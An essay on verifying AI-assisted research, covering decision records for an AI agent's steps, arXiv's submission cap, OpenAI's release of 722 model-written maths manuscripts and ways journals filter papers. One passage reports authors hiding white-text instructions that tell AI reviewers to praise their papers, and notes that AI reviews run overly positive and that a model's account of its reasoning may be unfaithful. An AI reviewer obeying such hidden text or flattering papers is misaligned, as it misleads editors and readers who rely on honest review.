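Suppose a statistician has joined the biologist's paper. Their record might begin with the agent's version and settings, the dates of the work and the number of runs. The main entries could look like this:

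| Step | Who or what did it | What people checked, and how | What nobody checked | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the gene from about 5,000 | The agent | The statistician repeated the search and allowed for the number of genes tested | Whether a combination of genes would predict resistance better | The statistician |
| Deciding what counts as "high" activity | The agent | The statistician tried three other definitions and found a similar gap | Whether the definition suits patients at other hospitals | The statistician |
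| Counting patients who did not respond | Code written by the agent | The statistician read the code and ran it again | Whether the hospital wrongly counted patients who stopped treatment because of side effects | The statistician for the code, the biologist for the data |
| Suggesting that the gene causes resistance | The agent | The biologist read the agent's argument | The causal link itself, which the authors have not tested | The biologist, who presents it as a hypothesis |

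A reviewer can see from this that errors in the hospital's records could still undermine the main finding. If the field normally expects researchers to check such records, V(g) for that finding is still 0, and the authors have more work to do before announcing it.

### Objections to fuller records

Stoyanov and Ilieva want the detail of a record to depend on how much the step matters to the conclusion, which would save time. If the biologist spent ten minutes documenting each of the 400 claims in the agent's report, she would need about 67 hours. Documenting the five claims behind a treatment recommendation would take her less than an hour, and software could log the agent's actions automatically.

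Records can also be false. An author might list a check that never happened, or let the agent fill in the whole record. Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge that a record does not prove a claim and that a model's account of its reasoning may not be faithful. Still, a reviewer can test a specific record. If an author writes that the statistician reran the code on 3 May, the journal can ask for the log, but it has no such way to check a statement like "we used AI responsibly". An author who knowingly signs a false entry also can't easily pass it off as carelessness.

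The most serious objection is that authors may suffer for being honest. If the biologist admits that nobody checked the hospital's records, a journal may reject her paper and accept a rival's that does not mention the problem. Other people may object to her using AI at all. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) sets a default of not using generative AI in the lab's own research. The lab strongly questions using AI to generate hypotheses but is more open to using it for code.

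ICMJE's threat to treat nondisclosure as misconduct helps only if someone can detect the nondisclosure. Journals could do more by requiring the same record from every author, including those who used no AI, so that a missing check would be easy to notice. Editors should then judge a paper by its checks rather than by the amount of AI used, as Stoyanov and Ilieva's rule implies. They might still reject the biologist's paper because an important check is missing, but that would be a fair reason.

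### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Better records will not help if nobody has time to read them. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers produce k times as many papers and total reviewing time stays the same, the time available for each paper falls to about 1/k of what it was.

The decline could be worse than that. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models reviewers who spend more time when they expect their reviewing to contribute more to science. When papers are hard to produce, strong researchers can distinguish themselves by producing more. Cheap AI makes it easier for weaker researchers to imitate them. In the model, once papers become easy enough to produce, reviewing time and verified knowledge can both fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement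 of reviewers' behavior.

arXiv, the main server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has already reached its limit. On 1 October 2026, it restricted every submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latest total led to almost 9,000 support tickets. If the volunteer moderators had as much time in total as in 2024, they could spend only about half as long on each paper.

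Boboris says that before AI, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, and moderators restricted the few who far exceeded it. arXiv describes the new cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Wen Le (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, explains that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places because moderators have spent time on it. Submissions in arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. arXiv also complained about "thin" papers with little content and "salami" papers that split one study into several.

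The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) calls the growth alarming but notes that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Members of a large collaboration could therefore take turns submitting, and ten co-authors could submit 20 papers a month.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, about 4 percent more than in September. Some prolific authors said there were good explanations for their output. One month's figures can't show whether the cap failed, because submissions might have risen faster without it.

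arXiv had already tried punishing individual authors. Since May, they have risked a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples such as citations to papers that do not exist and a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. It also does little about an analysis that is wrong but looks plausible.

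### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Five days after the cap began, OpenAI used GitHub, a site for sharing code, to publish 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. One of the two exceptions to the standard procedure was a paper on the Riemann zeta function that a person had edited for readability.

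OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the manuscripts as new results and says that many of the proofs have Lean versions. But OpenAI also warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and related fields. The company promised to fix problems quickly and keep earlier versions public.

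News reports gave several different totals, mostly because they were counting different things.

| Number | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | Long-standing open problems that OpenAI said the model had resolved | 21 September |
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model | Reported 7 October |
| 722 | Manuscripts | 6 October |
| 372 | Families of related results, often reported as "372 results" | 6 October |
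| 162 | Manuscripts checked in Lean | Reported 8 October |
| 290 | Results with Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard | 12 November |

The first number comes from OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published two weeks before the release. The figure of 162, or 22 percent of the manuscripts, comes from *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), on the French site Actu Alt Plus. Buzzard's later figure is probably higher partly because OpenAI had said it would keep adding Lean versions. By then, Lean code was available for either 40 percent of the manuscripts or 78 percent of the families, depending on which he was counting. The code did not always state the paper's main theorem.

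Few people had examined the remaining manuscripts when they appeared, and Constantin reports that a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem doubted that anyone had properly checked them all. Experts have since studied some of the best-known results. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, November 2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved OpenAI's faster method for multiplying large matrices. It may take much longer for anyone to read an obscure manuscript without Lean code.

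OpenAI had been more cautious in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, which then formalised every argument in Lean.

Before the October release, OpenAI consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine unpaid scholars independent of AI companies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. AGMAI recommends that anyone who fully understands an AI-assisted paper post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual.

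If nobody understands the paper, AGMAI wants the company to do more of the work. The company should search for earlier sources of the ideas and write the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. It should formalise the proof if possible, or say clearly how much it has formalised. For each result, it should also publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should put the results in a repository that no AI company controls, together with an account of how many similar problems the model failed to solve.

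OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the number of problems attempted but only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and it used its own GitHub repository while it looked for alternatives. The number of attempts is useful because it suggests how often the model produced a result, which was for roughly one problem in eleven (372 families from about 4,000 problems), although one family may cover several problems. It doesn't show how many of the 372 are correct.

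OpenAI did not follow AGMAI's opening request to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of disregarding the norms of research and called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". AGMAI gives advice but has no power over any company's decisions, for which it holds that company responsible.

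### Which papers should get through?

Journals and repositories have several ways to limit what they admit. Each one makes different mistakes.

| Filter | What it could wrongly admit | What it could wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Two poor papers a month from each person | A productive researcher's third good paper |
| Endorsement by named people | Papers whose endorsers barely read them | Correct results that nobody yet understands, and work by people without contacts |
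| Required machine check | Proofs of the wrong formal statement | Correct proofs that nobody has formalised, and nearly all empirical findings |
| Separate venue for unchecked AI output | Almost anything, though a label warns readers | Little, but good results may go unread |
| AI-assisted review | Errors that the reviewing model shares | Correct papers that contradict what the model expects |

A cap can be enforced without working out whether AI wrote a paper. If rejected papers count toward it, authors also have a reason to check their work before submitting. But a cap applies regardless of quality. At two manuscripts a month, one person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722, even though Lean had already checked some of them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) warns that such limits can create problems of access and fairness, and finds better evidence that AI policies are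 spreading than that they work.

Endorsement works best when the endorser says exactly what they are vouching for. A repository would have turned away the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis if it had required an endorser who understood the whole argument, but it could have accepted an endorsement of just the formal statement and the checks.

For mathematics, a machine check is the strongest of these filters, as long as a person confirms the statement. It doesn't ensure that anyone will read, teach or use the proof, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered essential. The biologist's paper could never pass such a check, so a journal that publishes empirical work needs another filter, such as a record of what people tested.

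AI-assisted review is already common. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. It also cites an analysis of 11,000 AI-generated reviews, which were more positive and more overconfident than human ones. Some authors have used white text to hide instructions telling AI reviewers to praise their papers. AI seems more helpful when it advises reviewers than when it replaces them. In a randomised study of 20,000 reviews, AI feedback made the human reviewers' comments clearer and easier to act on.

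Faster checking may not shorten the queue. Suppose a journal's reviewers can handle 1,000 papers a month, and AI checking tools raise that to 1,250. If AI writing tools raise submissions from 1,000 to 1,400, authors will wait longer than before. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion more generally and emphasizes the problem of papers of marginal value, which error-checking programs cannot remove.

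*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) argues for keeping an unrefereed server alongside reviewed journals. Suppose an AI system gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. A share s of the papers repeat its answer, and each of the others is right with probability q. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI, but they accept each dissenting paper only with probability r. A summary that follows the majority of published papers will then be right only if s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

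If q is 0.9 and every dissenting paper is accepted, the majority is right as long as fewer than 44 percent of papers repeat the AI. If reviewers reject half the dissenting papers, that limit falls to 26 percent. On this argument, arXiv made a mistake in October 2025 when it began to require prior peer review for survey and position papers in computer science, because any bias the reviewers had would then affect which papers arXiv accepted.

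The model covers a summary of many papers, however, and the majority of papers can't protect a doctor who relies on a single unrefereed one. A separate venue therefore needs clear labels, and authors need a reason to disclose their use of AI rather than hide it to get into an ordinary venue.

A repository could give them one by auditing a random sample of decision records and banning authors who falsify them. If it audited 5 percent of submissions, someone who submitted two false records every month would have about a 71 percent chance of having at least one of them audited within a year. At arXiv's September volume, this would require about 2,000 audits a month. Auditing 1 percent would require only about 400, but the chance of catching that author within a year would fall to 21 percent, even if auditors recognised every false record they checked.
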